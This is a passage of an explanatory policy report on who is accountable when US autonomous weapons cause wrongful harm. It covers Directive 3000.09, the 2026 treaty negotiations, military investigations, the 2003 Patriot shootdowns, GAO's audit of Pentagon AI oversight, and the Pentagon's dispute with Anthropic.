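The groups also objected to the new definition of an unintended engagement. In 2012 it covered force "resulting in damage to" people or things that operators had not meant to target. Since 2023 it has covered force "against" them. If a drone hits the right tank and the blast destroys the house next door, the old wording arguably covered the house and the new wording does not. A Department official told the groups that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Under either wording, the commander must count the damage to the house when judging proportionality, so the change affects what engineers must minimize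 more than what a commander is responsible for.

The official confirmed that the Department had replaced "shall" with "will" only to follow its style guide. But the Department deliberately removed "control" from several passages. The 2012 text called for systems robust enough to avoid "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 version drops the phrase. The official explained that people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment".

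### Control or judgment

The critics' main remedy is a treaty that requires "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, wants to ban autonomous weapons that cannot meet this standard or that target people, and to regulate the rest. The campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026) says accountability "can only be possible" with meaningful human control. This overstates the case, because a state can be responsible for an unlawful attack whatever control its officers had. The claim is closer to the truth for individuals, because people who understand a weapon and can limit it have fewer excuses.

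"Control" need not mean steering the weapon by hand. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty listed what the Geneva draft then included under "human control and judgment":

- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on such things as the type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
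- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

The Pentagon already accepts much of this. Its directive includes limits on time and area, and its AI principles call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That last condition would still be hard to meet for a weapon like Horowitz's hypothetical missile, which nobody can recall after launch.

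Suppose a commander fires that missile at an area that was empty of civilians according to every available report, and an airliner strays in. The commander exercised judgment but had no control once the airliner appeared. On the US view, the commander is not at fault if the airliner was unforeseeable. Under a treaty that required the ability to deactivate the weapon, firing the missile would itself have been a violation, and the state would be responsible for it. Some deaths that the US view treats as accidents would therefore be the result of a violation under a control rule. Such a rule would not help if the off switch failed without warning, and it would not remove contractor immunity.

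The United States opposes such a rule partly because it rejects any single threshold, just as it rejects one for "appropriate" judgment, and partly because it considers existing law sufficient. Mako and Al-Thani describe two further objections in their Lieber Institute article. A fixed standard could put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and focusing too much on technical control over the machine can obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators.

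The complaint about a single threshold is weak against the wording that many states now support, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because that wording is about as flexible as "appropriate levels". The argument about enemies is a reason to reject limits, but it is irrelevant to who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The last objection is the strongest, and the war in Gaza illustrates it. Mako and Al-Thani recount that Israeli operators often spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, although its reported error rate was 10 percent. Lavender only proposed targets, so people formally controlled every strike, but they exercised very little judgment. Mako and Al-Thani conclude that the "appropriate" judgment US policy requires can also become a formality when targets arrive faster than people can think about them.

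At the March 2026 session, US delegates proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care". An inspector could look for signs of "human control", such as an off switch and a time limit, before an attack, but good faith depends largely on what the commander honestly believed. In an investigation, the US phrase would therefore protect an honest commander who used an uncontrollable weapon, unless "care" means that the commander should have refused to use it. The US directive does not define "care", so the phrase brings that uncertainty into the talks.

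### The 2026 negotiations

More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at that session. By September, 76 states were ready to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Seventy of the 76 were among the 128 parties to the weapons convention.

Human Rights Watch says the expert group's final report that month affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. The United States thus joined a consensus on a term its delegates had refused in March. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, and the final text no longer mentions design and development or requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those qualities help a commander foresee what a weapon will do and help an investigator work out afterwards what it did. Two of them, reliability and traceability, are among the Pentagon's own AI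 principles.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, ABC News reported. By mid-conference, Stop Killer Robots' count of supporters had grown to 98 states, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia held up the agenda on the opening day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that two EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

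Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The headline names both countries, but in Løvold's account the United States had helped to weaken earlier drafts and Russia was the last state holding out.

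Because the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", any one of them can still block binding rules in 2028. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue it outside the convention, where they would not need consensus. The United States could not veto such a treaty, but it would not be bound by it unless it joined.

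## What makes anyone answer for the harm in practice?

Since no treaty on autonomous weapons binds the United States, what happens after a wrong strike depends mostly on the US military's own procedures. Commanders investigate the strike and decide whether to punish anyone. Senior officials should have approved the weapon beforehand, unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

### Reporting, investigation and discipline

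The Department handles a wrong strike by an autonomous weapon much as it would any other. Its 2020 directive on the law of war program requires troops, civilian staff and contractors to report incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war. A unit commander or another responsible official judges whether the information is credible enough to require a report.

This test does not fit well with the accident rule, the US interpretation that a malfunction alone is not a violation. An officer who quickly blames a malfunction might decide that there is nothing to report, although only an investigation could show whether somebody had skipped a check. Other rules cover some of these cases. Combatant commanders must order a legal investigation into friendly fire, and a 2023 instruction required commands to assess reports of civilian harm even if the strike was lawful. But in 2025 the Department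 moved to close the offices that supported the work on civilian harm.

Military safety investigators, whose job is to prevent similar accidents, can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements to punish anyone. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline. An engineer's most candid account of why a drone mistook a bus for a truck could therefore help improve later drones without ever reaching a prosecutor.

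Penalties run from a reprimand to a court-martial. For a careless operator or commander, the most likely charge is dereliction of duty. The prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. The duty can come from a regulation, an order or even a unit's standard procedure, so a prosecutor could probably cite the clause in Directive 3000.09 that requires care. The directive itself sets no penalty, but military law might provide one. No publicly known case has tested this.

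The 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how the US military handles a grave mistake. The crew of a US gunship mistook the hospital for a building that Taliban fighters had seized, and 42 people died. Military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of war, but they did not call this a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. Most of the errors were human, made within a few hours by people who were talking to each other. With an autonomous weapon, some of the errors could be in software and test reports that are years old.

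### Who must approve a weapon

Directive 3000.09 adds a check, called the senior review, before anyone can use the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, three officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group that includes the Department's lawyers, testers and AI office advises them. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, the Department must test it again.

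An investigator can use the review to identify up to four officials who accepted the weapon's known failings. In 2020, the United States listed officials who authorize acquisition among the responsible individuals. However, the directive sets no consequence for a bad approval, and the officials may have left office long before the weapon kills anyone by mistake.

Many weapons never reach these officials, because the Department of Defense exempted four kinds in the 2023 directive:

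- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against materiel targets.

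"Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, but an aircraft with a pilot inside is presumably still materiel. The second exemption covers the Phalanx gun and most likely also the Patriot, the air-defense missile system that killed three allied airmen in 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023). The legal review is still required. A waiver is most tempting in a war, when troops would use the weapon heavily and testers have had the least time with it. Less testing also leaves commanders with less to answer for.

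### What outsiders can see

The Department said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no program had met the criteria or that the Department had granted waivers.

Officials have said less about weapon reviews since the 2023 rewrite. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* recounts months of questions that year about which weapons had been reviewed. A spokesperson replied that the Department could not comment on any particular system and gave no reason. In August 2023, one senior expert said that the review process had started but that the details were classified. Some weapons have probably entered review, but the public cannot tell which ones or whether the reviewers have ever rejected one.

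Congress has passed laws that give it more information about the Department's autonomous weapons. The first three rows below are law, as described by the Congressional Research Service, and the last comes from a Senate bill.

| Defense act | What the Department must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons, within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | A yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
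| Fiscal 2026 | Any waiver under the directive |
| Fiscal 2027 (Senate version) | Incidents involving autonomous weapons, and details of AI safety testing |

The first duty means that if the Department did update the directive in September 2026, the defense committees should have heard about it by October, even though the public did not. But none of the three laws requires the Department to tell Congress about a strike that went wrong. The Senate's incident reporting requirement, which NOTUS describes, would be the first of these duties to cover what happens after a weapon is in use.

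The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved a defense bill with rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The bill also contains a provision by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona intended to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The bill was still pending in the fall, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards. The Senate's provisions will not bind anyone unless they survive negotiations with the House. Even then, Congress could hold hearings or cut a program's funding, but it could not discipline an officer.

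### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented test of these accountability mechanisms came before the directive, when US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's computer classifies what its radar detects, and in automatic mode it can fire without a further command.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

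A British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004. It found fault almost everywhere except in a single person's decision:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered threats from around the world and not just Iraq's.
- Training had taught the crew to recognize generic threats, not false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
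- The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, which was enough for the system to fire because it was in automatic mode. People were at the consoles throughout, but by his account none of them decided to shoot at White's aircraft.

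In a report released in 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the Patriot system's poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defense units, and largely automatic operation, which taught crews to trust the software. Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged, so even rare errors were likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

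Neither Patriot shootdown is publicly known to have led to a court-martial, though military authorities may have issued reprimands without publishing them. The Air Force did punish Major Harry Schmidt, a US pilot who killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan in 2002 when he bombed their unit after a controller had told him to hold fire. Schmidt first faced manslaughter charges but eventually received a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700 for dereliction of duty. The penalty was light, but the Air Force could trace the deaths to one pilot who dropped a bomb despite an order to hold fire. In the Patriot cases, it was hard to identify one person who was much more at fault than the others.

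The Patriot inquiries led to useful recommendations for safer equipment and training, but that is not the same as holding someone responsible. The British government could run its own inquiry because the dead were allied airmen, whereas a family in a town under attack would usually depend on the US military to investigate itself.

### Guidelines without enforcement

The Department's AI guidelines should now catch early some of the kinds of failure that occurred in 2003, such as poor training and too little attention to false alarms. The guidelines are six "tenets" that a deputy secretary set out in a 2021 memo to put the AI principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the Department applies the tenets.

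For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department, including all the main services, about one AI project each. Four of the ten officials who replied said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to Eisner. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that an Air Force respondent complained of commercial models whose data and algorithms the service could not properly see.

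These numbers cannot be generalized to the whole Department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, because GAO did not choose a representative sample. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the answers date from the summer of 2025, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Not all ten uses were weapons. GAO therefore did not show that Pentagon weapons generally break the guidelines.

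Its evidence on enforcement is stronger because it concerns the central office. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, the Department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. The Department agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem, but it had done neither by 22 October.

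The answers about monitoring matter most for responsibility, because what a commander can be expected to know about a weapon in service depends heavily on monitoring. If nobody tracks how often the software confuses buses with trucks, a later investigator will find few warnings that the commander ignored.

In a January 2026 speech, Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed first, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

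### Commanders and vendors

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" at every level of command for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The clause would cover a commander who used AI to spy on Americans unlawfully, but it does not mention one whose drone hits the wrong bus abroad. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

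Another clause, which matters more for weapons, requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

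Suppose a supplier discovers that its target-recognition model fails in fog. Under this clause, it should not be able to switch the model off, and it would need approval for a substantial fix. It would have to tell the government. An official who received the warning and left the model in use would find it hard to claim not to have known about the problem. The clause therefore moves responsibility toward the government, provided that the warning leaves a record and reaches someone with the power to act.

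The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The drafters cut the word "control" from several passages in 2023, but it may return, at least for AI, because the update that Trump ordered must be consistent with the memorandum.

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows the same preference for keeping decisions inside the government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the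 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

The Department insists that it alone decides which lawful uses to make of a model, so it cannot blame the supplier for failing to prevent one of those uses. If a defect causes the harm instead, contractor immunity may leave the victim with nobody to sue.

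A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could add a level to the chain of command. Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders have since set deadlines for establishing it. If the command directs operations rather than only preparing forces for them, its officers will also have the duty of care set out in the directive.

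### "Always in the loop"

The Department official who told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command also said that policy ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Directive 3000.09 does not require this. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service says their kind of autonomy is also known as "human out of the loop".

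If a person approves each strike, investigators can start by asking that person what the screen showed. If nobody does, they have to work back to whoever launched the weapon, perhaps hours earlier, and find out what that person knew about its limits. They need training records, test results and the weapon's logs for this, most of which the Department holds.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone answers for the harm either. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. If someone approved that strike, as the Department's statement implies, that person did not catch the error. Whoever should have updated the data may be partly at fault, but the directive's care clause would probably not cover them.
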